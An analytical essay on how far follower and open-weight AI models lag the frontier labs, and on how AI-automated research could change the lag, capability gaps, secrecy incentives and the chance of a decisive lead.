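Chip shortages should push followers further behind, while AI agents should help them catch up. The combined effect should show in how long followers take to match the leaders' scores. Most attempts to measure this lag compare open-weight models, in recent years mainly Chinese ones, with the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For the best open-weight models of 2026, estimates of the lag range from two to ten months.

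### How to measure a lag

The usual method is to take a follower's score on some test and find the day a leader first reached it:

lag = D − T(S)

A follower's lag is D − T(S), where D is the day its model came out, S is the model's score, and T(S) is the day a leader first released a model that scored S or more. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this to Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score.

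By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no open-weight model had beaten Kimi. Any lag grows by a day every day until a follower releases something better. A follower that releases a model every four months, and is three months behind at each release, is seven months behind just before the next one. Its average lag is three months if measured only on release days and five months if measured every day.

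Tiny differences in score can also change the measured lag. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5 scored 150.00 in August 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.16 in April 2026. Counting from GPT-5 would put Qwen more than eight months behind. But GPT-5 falls 0.16 points short of Qwen's score, so the count starts from Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.45 in November 2025, and the lag is five months. The margin of error on Qwen's score is several points, so we can't tell from the data which figure is right.

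As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, this method is backward-looking. It measures how old the leader's equivalent model is, but nobody can measure how long followers will need to match the leader's current model until they do. If a leader has just made an advance that will take two years to copy, the measured lag will show it only gradually.

### Has the lag been shrinking?

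Epoch AI's earlier estimate, which used models released up to October 2025, put the best open-weight models an average of three months and about seven ECI points behind. From January 2026 the averages were four months and eight points. The change is too small to mean much, because Epoch AI has revised individual scores by more than that. For example, OpenAI's o3 was about six points below GPT-5 in the earlier data but less than three points below it in the later data.

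Two series based on data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis differ on whether the lag has shrunk. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) scores models of all ages on one version of the firm's Intelligence Index and keeps only the 23 open-weight models that beat every earlier open-weight model. The lag falls from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Raschka uses the firm's Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time, and finds no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in summer 2026.

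The disagreement is mostly about 2024. On Raschka's index, an open-weight model was already close behind the leaders in July 2024, so the lag had little room to shrink after that. The Intelligence Index uses tests that are hard for today's models, and yaroslavvb warns that it ranks the weakest old models unreliably.

The analysis firm SemiAnalysis divides the period into three eras and gives each its own benchmarks, so that old models aren't scored on new tests. On the first era's tests, Llama 2 scored 39.9 in 2023, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open-weight models didn't close that gap until July 2024. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that open-weight models have caught up with each era's first leading model in half the time it took in the previous era. They took 8.5 months for reasoning models and between 4.8 and six months for agents.

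This result depends on what counts as catching up. Both Cloutier and colleagues and Raschka measure the lag for reasoning models from OpenAI's release of o1-preview in September 2024. Raschka counts R1 as having caught up, which gives a lag of 130 days. Cloutier and colleagues find that R1 was still 12 points short, so they count an updated R1 released four months later. If they had counted the original R1, the lag would have grown slightly between the reasoning and agent eras instead of shrinking.

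The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight and closed models on tests of hacking ability, and its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also reports a shorter lag than before. Several of these series appear below, with Raschka's figures converted from days to months.

| Series | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average | 3 months (to October 2025) | 4 months (from January 2026) |
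| yaroslavvb | 9.8 months (December 2024) | 3.4 months (June 2026) |
| Raschka | 2.3 months (July 2024) | 2.1 months (November 2026) |
| Cloutier and colleagues | 8.5 months (reasoning) | 4.8 to 6 months (agents) |
| AISI, hacking only | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (mid-2026) |

People who follow open models closely are just as divided. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (February 2026), Lambert put the lag at about six months and thought it was holding steady. He had expected it to grow because American labs spend so much more. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin extrapolated a shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index to zero. On the predicted day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

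### One model, five lags

DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, shows how much the choice of test matters.

| Test | Leader's model with a similar score | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated attack on a company network | None (worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | At least 7 months |
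| Tests by the US government in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

The last figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. To combine its tests, CAISI (2026) treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ (theta), each question has a difficulty δ (delta), and CAISI looks for the values that best explain which models solved which questions, assuming that

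chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On the resulting scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task were about 12 times as high.

DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 performed similarly on mathematics competitions. In one, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved them all. The gap was much larger on tests with unpublished questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% at translating programs into other programming languages, while GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On abstract puzzles, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

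CAISI committed to these tests before seeing the results, which makes its eight-month estimate more credible than one based on benchmarks DeepSeek picked. However, the estimate partly reflects how CAISI weights the subjects. Hacking and abstract puzzles, two of DeepSeek's weakest subjects, each count for a fifth of the total, even though CAISI tested each with a single benchmark. In mathematics, DeepSeek is much less than eight months behind.

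An analysis of 17 benchmarks found the same pattern across many models. For each score threshold, usually set five percentage points apart, it measured how many months after the first closed model an open-weight model passed. By spring 2026, open-weight models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Both lags had been shortest around the release of R1 and had grown since.

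A likely reason for the difference is that followers prepare for public tests. The questions may end up in followers' training data, or followers may build practice tasks that closely resemble the test, as Cloutier and colleagues note. CAISI found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 well below Claude Opus 4.6 on a software test that no lab could have trained on, although AISI had found the two models about equal on its short hacking tasks.

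The private tests may also exaggerate the lag. Some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies' software sometimes makes a model perform slightly worse. Private benchmarks also cover different subjects than public ones. All three reasoning benchmarks in the 17-benchmark analysis were private, so the effect of secrecy is hard to separate from the effect of subject.

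### Closed followers and unreleased models

Open-weight models are convenient to study, but they aren't the only followers. Meta's closed model Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.3. That put Meta only half as far behind as the average open-weight leader, though the scores are too uncertain to conclude much from one model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out in December. A series that follows only open-weight models can miss a closed follower that has nearly caught up. It can also change just because a company decides to start or stop publishing weights.

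Leaders' unreleased models bias the measured lag in the other direction. Cloutier and colleagues report that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They assume Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable. If so, a follower that matched Fable four months after its release was almost eight months behind. That adjustment is too large if the follower also spends months testing its own model before release.

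These two examples suggest that the hidden part of the lag has shrunk since 2023, which would mean followers have gained more than release dates show. But a leader may hold back some models much longer than others, and two cases are too few to establish a trend.

### What each hypothesis predicts

If AI has sped up research since 2024, its effect on the lag and the capability gap should depend on whom it helped most. The table assumes that the leader's pace doubles, as METR estimates Anthropic's has, and that followers spend the whole lag on imitation.

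| Effect of AI | Leader's pace | Calendar lag | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Discovery twice as fast, imitation no faster | Doubles | Unchanged | Doubles |
| Both twice as fast | Doubles | Halves | Unchanged |
| Discovery twice as fast, imitation four times | Doubles | Falls to a quarter | Halves |

Withholding models complicates the predictions. Suppose a six-month lag consists of two months in which the leader keeps its model to itself and four months of imitation. If AI makes both discovery and imitation twice as fast, the lag falls only to four months, because AI doesn't shorten the withholding period. The leader is moving twice as fast, so the capability gap grows by a third. An observer might conclude that AI speeds up discovery more than imitation, even though it has sped up both equally.

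The last row fits the measured lags worst. Only yaroslavvb's series falls to close to a quarter of its starting level, and most of that fall happened too early for AI agents to explain it. DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024, and less than a month later R1 was about four months behind, though on Raschka's index. DeepSeek had moved from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. Cloutier and colleagues found a fall of 30% to 45%, which is closer to what an equal speed-up would produce. The lags that Epoch AI and Raschka measured hardly changed, which fits the first two rows.

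The capability gap should help to distinguish those rows. Epoch AI's gap rose from seven points to eight, far less than the doubling predicted in the second row. But the leaders' pace, estimated roughly by dividing the gap by the lag, was 2.3 points a month in the earlier period and 2 in the later one. If the leaders didn't speed up on this index, we can't use it to tell who gained more from a faster pace.

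The size of the gap also depends on when someone measures it. When Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026, it was six ECI points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the difference grew to almost eight. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the gap between the best open and closed models was down to five points on 1 September.

Other measures are more favourable to followers. Bloomberg Intelligence found that American models outperformed Chinese ones by 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). This is weak evidence that followers are catching up, because a percentage gap can also shrink when the leaders have few questions left to get right.

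Mozilla used METR's measure, which is the length of tasks a model can complete and has no such ceiling. It estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones, with open models 4.4 months behind. On these estimates, the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open one can. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Dborin's missed prediction is a reason to doubt such extrapolations, but the difference in rates is what one would expect if AI helped imitation more than leading labs' research.

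### Hacking as a test case

AI models' hacking ability rose suddenly in 2026, which makes it a useful test of whether followers fall behind when leaders speed up. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains UK AISI had seen. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, the best open-weight model, was far below the leaders. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

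Followers closed much of this gap within months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a model Moonshot released in October with one Anthropic released in June. The lag is four months, or five if measured to the release of Kimi's weights, and both figures are within the range AISI estimated in July. Using Epoch AI's hacking index, Barry finds a somewhat longer lag for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

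A sudden advance by the leaders seems to have left followers about as many months behind as before, though the gap in ability was very wide for a time. This resembles the second row of the table, in which AI speeds up discovery but not imitation. The same pattern would also appear without automated research, since followers need time to copy any large advance. Anthropic had moved on to stronger models by the time Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5.

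### Why the series can't settle the question

Several other things changed at the same time as AI's role in research. Distillation shortened the lag, and Lambert thinks it is a large part of how open models keep up. It can speed up imitation even at a lab whose agents do no research. The leaders' growing supply of chips should have lengthened the lag, and may have hidden a benefit that followers got from AI. The lag didn't grow, and Lambert suggests this is because each additional improvement takes a much larger increase in computing power.

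Reasoning models produced the sharpest change in the data. Followers caught up quickly in early 2025 because OpenAI's method took so few resources to copy. The 17-benchmark analysis found that the lag later grew, but some of that growth may just be a return to normal. Followers appear to be catching up fast if the trend line starts with DeepSeek V3, but falling behind if it starts with R1. AI agents could do little research when either model was released.

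Leaders also began to release models more often. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic released a leading model every 213 days on average in the first era, 120 days in the second and 51 days in the third. When releases are more frequent, rivals see each advance sooner. Each advance is also smaller, so followers can match it sooner. The lag could therefore have fallen by months without anyone getting better at imitation.

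The data are consistent with AI speeding up imitation and leading labs' research equally, speeding up one moderately more than the other, or having almost no effect on either. They make it unlikely that the leaders have already pulled away from their followers, and they give little support to the idea that AI has made imitation several times faster while barely helping discovery.

Collecting more release dates may not help much, because heavy use of agents is recent. Amodei dates the drastic acceleration to about summer 2026, and only a handful of important open-weight models have come out since. A study inside a following lab, like METR's at Anthropic, could be more informative. It could record when researchers first learned of a rival's advance, how long they took to match it on a private test, and which parts of the work agents shortened.

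## What faster copying does to the length of a lead

Timings like these would be enough to work out how automation changes a lead. Suppose the leader conceals an advance for H months. Copying it then takes F months of work that agents can't shorten, such as a training run, and A months of work that they can. If agents do that work s times faster, the follower's lag is

lag = H + F + A/s

The capability gap is the leader's pace multiplied by this lag. If we set the leader's pace before automation to 1, the gap is measured in months of progress at that pace. A gap of 12 then means the leader is ahead by as much progress as it used to make in a year.

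Now suppose automation multiplies the leader's pace by m and divides the follower's lag by f. The new gap is

(old pace × m) × (old lag / f) = old gap × m / f

The formula has the same form as Epoch AI's test for tricks that save computing power. The gap stays the same if m and f are equal, widens if m is larger, and narrows if f is larger.

The model is only an illustration. It has one leader and one follower, the follower only copies, and the leader's pace is steady both before and after automation.

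### Working through a six-month lead

Suppose a follower is six months behind a leader that conceals nothing, and spends three of those months on training and three on work that agents can do. If agents do that work three times faster, it takes one month. The lag then falls to four months, so f is 1.5.

The change in the gap depends on how much the leader speeds up. If the leader's whole process runs three times faster, the gap doubles from six to 12 months of progress at the old rate, even though the follower arrives two months sooner. If the leader also spends half its time on work that agents can't shorten, its pace rises only 1.5 times and the gap stays at six months.

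Concealment widens the gap even when both labs speed up equally. If the leader has always hidden its advances for two months, the lag before automation was eight months rather than six. Automation cuts the lag to six months, but the gap grows from eight to nine. If the leader starts hiding its advances only when automation arrives, the lag stays at six months and the gap grows from six to nine.

| Part of the leader's process that speeds up | Concealment | Lag before | Lag after | Gap before | Gap after |
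|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | None | 6 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Half of it | None | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Half of it | 2 months, before and after | 8 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Half of it | 2 months, only after | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

Counted from exposure, copying becomes 1.5 times faster in every row, even where the gap grows.

A leader's whole process would not realistically triple in speed. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. But the assumption that half of the process stays fixed is only a convenient one, and waiting may take up a smaller share of discovery than of copying. The table below uses the earlier example, in which a discovery takes 21 months of research and three of training, and a copy takes three months of research and three of training.

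| How much faster agents do research | Leader's speed-up | Follower's speed-up | Lag | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faster | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 |
| 3 times | 2.4 | 1.5 | 4 months | 9.6 |
| 10 times | 4.7 | 1.8 | 3.3 months | 15.5 |
| Instantly | 8 | 2 | 3 months | 24 |

Training is half of the follower's time but only an eighth of the leader's, so even perfect agents couldn't make the follower more than twice as fast. But if the slow part is choosing what to try, the follower gains more, because the leader has already made most of the choices. In the earlier example, where agents sped up engineering but not choosing what to try, inventing became 1.8 times faster and copying 5.5 times faster, which would shrink a gap of six to two.

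### How much faster the leader might go

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate how fast software would improve if AI did all of a leading lab's research. They imagine a lab replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Their median guess is that software would at first improve eight times as fast as it did between 2020 and 2024, with a range from two to 32 times.

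Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to growth in computing power. They assume computing power stays fixed, so if software progress becomes eight times faster, overall progress becomes four times faster. A follower six months behind would then have to cut its lag to six weeks to keep the capability gap from growing.

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that full automation would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years. At ten times the old pace, the follower would have only 18 days. They don't put much faith in the specific numbers, which depend heavily on guesswork.

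A three-month training run would make either target impossible, but training runs may get shorter too. In one version of the model, labs use some of their software progress to train models faster, and the broad conclusion is the same. A follower would benefit only after obtaining the better software.

### Leads in ideas and leads in time

In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even gradual AI progress could allow one project to dominate the world. He thought a 30-year technological lead would have been enough for this during and after the Industrial Revolution. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years to about four months would be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common.

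In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he later retracted a key part of the argument. He had confused leads measured in ideas with leads measured in time. A project that knows 30 things its rivals don't is three years ahead if those rivals learn ten a year, but less than four months ahead if they learn 100.

If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the lead in time doesn't change. Kokotajlo compares such projects to two cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries instead, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the time between them shrinks dramatically.

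If competitors share none of their work, f is 1 and the gap grows as fast as the leader's pace, but if they share nearly all of it, f is close to m and the gap hardly changes. AI labs fall between these extremes because they copy much of one another's work, but months late.

A commenter asked Kokotajlo whether the power to dominate depends on a lead in ideas rather than a lead in time. He replied "Maybe", but his rule of thumb implies that it does. Thirty years at the old pace, three years at ten times that pace and 0.3 years at 100 times that pace all produce the same capability gap, so the gap is a better measure of strategic advantage than the number of years.

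### What a lab can charge for being first

The calendar lag matters more to a lab trying to recover the cost of an advance, because the lab can charge extra only until somebody matches the advance. Suppose an advance costs $2 billion to develop and brings in an additional $500 million a month while it is unique. The lab makes a $1 billion profit if the advance stays unique for six months, but only breaks even if it is matched after four.

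If the lab also makes advances 1.5 times as often, its yearly income from being ahead stays the same, because the extra advances make up for the shorter time that each is unique. But the lab also pays for 1.5 times as many advances, so automation must cut the cost of each by a third to keep its profit the same.

The period in which a lab can sell something that nobody else has starts when the lab releases the model, so concealment lengthens the lag but doesn't extend this period.

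Customers also care how much worse a follower's product is. Second Thoughts judged in spring 2026 that a lag of about eight months was enough to make an AI product uncompetitive. If that is because of the difference in quality, a lag of just over five months would be equally damaging once the leader moved 1.5 times as fast.

### How a follower overtakes

A follower cannot overtake the leader by copying alone. It has to make discoveries of its own, and the leader has to be slow to copy them.

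Suppose two labs both discover and copy, and their discoveries don't overlap. Each has all its own discoveries and all but the most recent of the other's. The leader's advantage is then

(leader's discoveries per month × follower's copying lag) − (follower's discoveries per month × leader's copying lag)

If the leader makes two discoveries a month and the follower makes one, and the leader takes two months to copy a discovery while the follower takes four, then the follower is missing eight of the leader's discoveries and the leader is missing two of the follower's. The leader is therefore six ahead. If the follower hid its work so well that the leader needed ten months to copy it, the leader would be missing ten discoveries, and the follower would be two ahead despite making discoveries at half the leader's rate.

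If automation halved both copying lags, it would also halve the lead, but it wouldn't change who holds it. Second Thoughts notes that Chinese developers publish many of their advances, while leading American labs now rarely publish theirs. By publishing, the Chinese labs give up one of their few chances to get ahead.

A follower may also be unable to skip steps. Aghion (1997), in *Competition and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, analyses an industry where firms that are behind must catch up with the leader before they can compete to pass it. AI is like this when one advance depends on another, as good reasoning models depend on strong pre-trained ones. Faster copying then helps followers overtake indirectly, by letting them catch up and compete for the lead more often.

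A radically new approach could let a newcomer skip the steps. Second Thoughts considers it at least as likely that the current leaders would adopt the new idea, which would shorten their copying lag and end the newcomer's advantage.

OpenAI and Anthropic have already overtaken each other. According to Second Thoughts, nearly all insiders agreed in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had moved ahead in the areas that mattered. By spring, many regarded OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as equal to Anthropic's best generally available model. Both companies do a lot of original research, and both were close enough to the front that one good model could change the order.

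### RAND's model of a lasting lead

A leader can also extend its lead by using the extra money it earns from AI. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) includes this effect in a model of two blocs of countries. He assumes AI can do any work a person can, and looks for the conditions under which an early lead keeps growing.

The technology gap reflects how good each bloc's technology is, and the deployment gap how widely each uses AI. Both are logarithms of the ratio between leader and follower. After any initial advantage has faded, and as long as hardware isn't scarce, they change each year as follows:

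change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

The diffusion term, λx (lambda-x), is the net result of copying, which closes the technology gap, and self-improvement, which widens it. With λx at −0.14, the gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. λz is the equivalent term for deployment. β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI, and ρ measures how much use rises as technology improves.

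Both gaps close only if

λx + λz < 0 and λx × λz > β × ρ

Copying may therefore not be enough to keep the follower from falling further behind. If λx is −0.14, λz is −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.2, then βρ (0.04) is larger than λxλz (0.028), so the leader pulls away. It learns new things from its wider use of AI faster than the follower can learn what the leader already knows.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing the uncertain values at random from wide ranges. The blocs converged in about 21% of them. In another 28% they diverged, but the leader's income ended only about 30% higher on average. In the remaining 51%, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's.

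Lengthening the leader's head start from 3 to 24 months hardly affected how often the blocs converged, but it made extreme outcomes more common. In economies where investment responds quickly, the share of simulations with a hundredfold gap rose from 46% to 62%.

The diffusion term mattered much more. It was positive in 96% of the simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, meaning a technology lead reinforced itself despite copying. In nearly all the others, the leader used its higher income to buy more hardware.

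The percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew λx uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so it was positive in about five eighths of the simulations, and the blocs can never converge when it is positive. Roughly 1,500 simulations must have had a negative λx, and only 82 of them (about 5%) reached a hundredfold gap, compared with nearly 80% of those with a positive λx.

The top of the range also assumes that only the leader automates its AI research. Sytsma supposes that this makes software progress four times as fast, that half of the software progress counts, and that a quarter of the resulting advantage survives imitation and other kinds of diffusion:

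λx ≈ 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

The 1.4 is the yearly growth rate of software that doubles in efficiency every six months. If the follower's research also became four times as fast, the term in brackets would be 4 − 4 and the advantage would disappear. If it became three times as fast, λx would be about 0.18. The most extreme results therefore assume, contrary to premise 1, that followers can't use automated researchers too.

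Another problem is that this calculation has the technology gap growing by a fixed amount each year, but in the model λx multiplies the gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Beyond that point, the leader pulls away faster than the calculation justifies.

The bottom of the range looks unfavourable to followers too. If a follower made progress only by copying, a λx of −0.30 would put it an average of 3.3 years behind (1/0.30). Open-weight models typically lag by four months, which corresponds to a λx of −3. With λx at −3 and λz at −0.2, about nine in ten random combinations of β and ρ from Sytsma's ranges would meet the condition for convergence.

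A value of −3 favors followers too much, though. Sytsma's technology gap is a gap in productivity between whole economies, and good working methods spread more slowly than the ability to build a language model. He based the bottom of the range on how quickly companies' past research loses its value.

Sytsma also assumes that a follower closes the same proportion of the gap each year, however far behind it is. A follower that is far behind might close a larger proportion if it has more easy things to copy. Sytsma notes that in some cases the gap would then stop growing, though only after becoming very large.

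### When copying discourages invention

All these calculations assume that the leader keeps inventing, however soon others copy it. Aghion and colleagues argue that some threat of imitation makes firms invent more, because a firm with a close rival has to invent to escape the competition. But if imitation is too easy or quick, inventing is no longer profitable.

The example of the $2 billion advance can illustrate both effects. Suppose the lab gains nothing from being two advances ahead, so it waits until rivals have matched one advance before making another.

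| Time until rivals match an advance | Profit on each advance | Advances per year |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | $10 billion | 0.5 |
| 12 months | $4 billion | 1 |
| 6 months | $1 billion | 2 |
| 3 months | −$0.5 billion | 0 |

As copying gets faster, the lab invents more often, until copying is so fast that an advance can't earn back its cost. The lab then stops inventing. Real labs don't wait for rivals to catch up before they invent again, so faster copying would speed up their inventing less. The stopping point is realistic, though, because investors won't fund money-losing advances indefinitely.

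Aghion and colleagues expect AI-assisted reverse engineering to encourage invention mainly in industries where imitation has been rare. For years, AI labs have been matching one another within months, so they probably have less to gain from more competition and are closer to the point where it becomes harmful. Intense competition can also discourage firms that are already behind, because catching up earns them little.

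Automation should also lower the cost of inventing. If the advance in the example cost $1 billion, a three-month lead would yield a $500 million profit. The lab therefore still has a reason to invent if the cost of inventing falls at least as fast as the period of extra income shortens.

Aghion and colleagues model an extreme case where AI does the first step of each innovation instantly but people still have to do the second. In the model, new inventions replace old ones so quickly that nobody earns anything from the human step, and growth tapers off. This result depends on people remaining essential to research. A milder possibility is that inventors move into new kinds of products, where they have fewer imitators.

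A lab may also want to be first even when the extra sales don't cover its costs. Second Thoughts observes that early success brings in investment, customers and talented staff, which help a company keep succeeding. Some of these benefits can last after rivals have copied the product.

### How secrecy changes the lag

Aghion and colleagues expect inventors to keep secrets, which would also change the follower's lag. A lab can keep its method secret, which leaves followers more to work out, or withhold the model itself, which makes them start later.

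Automation makes hiding the method less useful. Suppose secrecy doubles the part of the follower's work that agents could do, from three months to six. Without agents, this adds three months to the lag. With agents that work three times faster than people, it adds only one month. Withholding the model for two months adds two months in either case. As copying gets faster, a leader therefore has more reason to withhold models, especially if it already publishes little about its methods.

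Withholding a model also widens the gap more when progress is fast. Each month of withholding used to add one month of progress to the gap. It now adds progress that used to take 1.5 months if the leader's pace has risen by half, or three months if its pace has tripled. But the lab has to wait longer for income from the model, and a rival may release something as good in the meantime.

Faster copying can thus prompt the leader to conceal its work for longer, which cancels some of the benefit to followers. When both labs have to wait for training, automation cuts the lag from six months to four. If the leader responds by withholding its models for two months, the lag returns to six and the gap grows from six to nine. Anyone who compared release dates would still measure a lag of four months and might conclude that followers were catching up.

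A leader can gain only so much by hiding its model, because rivals can make the same advance independently. Suppose a rival would need 12 months to do this without automation. If automation makes the rival's research three times faster, it will need only four months, however long the leader hides its model. The leader can delay this by keeping its best AI research system to itself.
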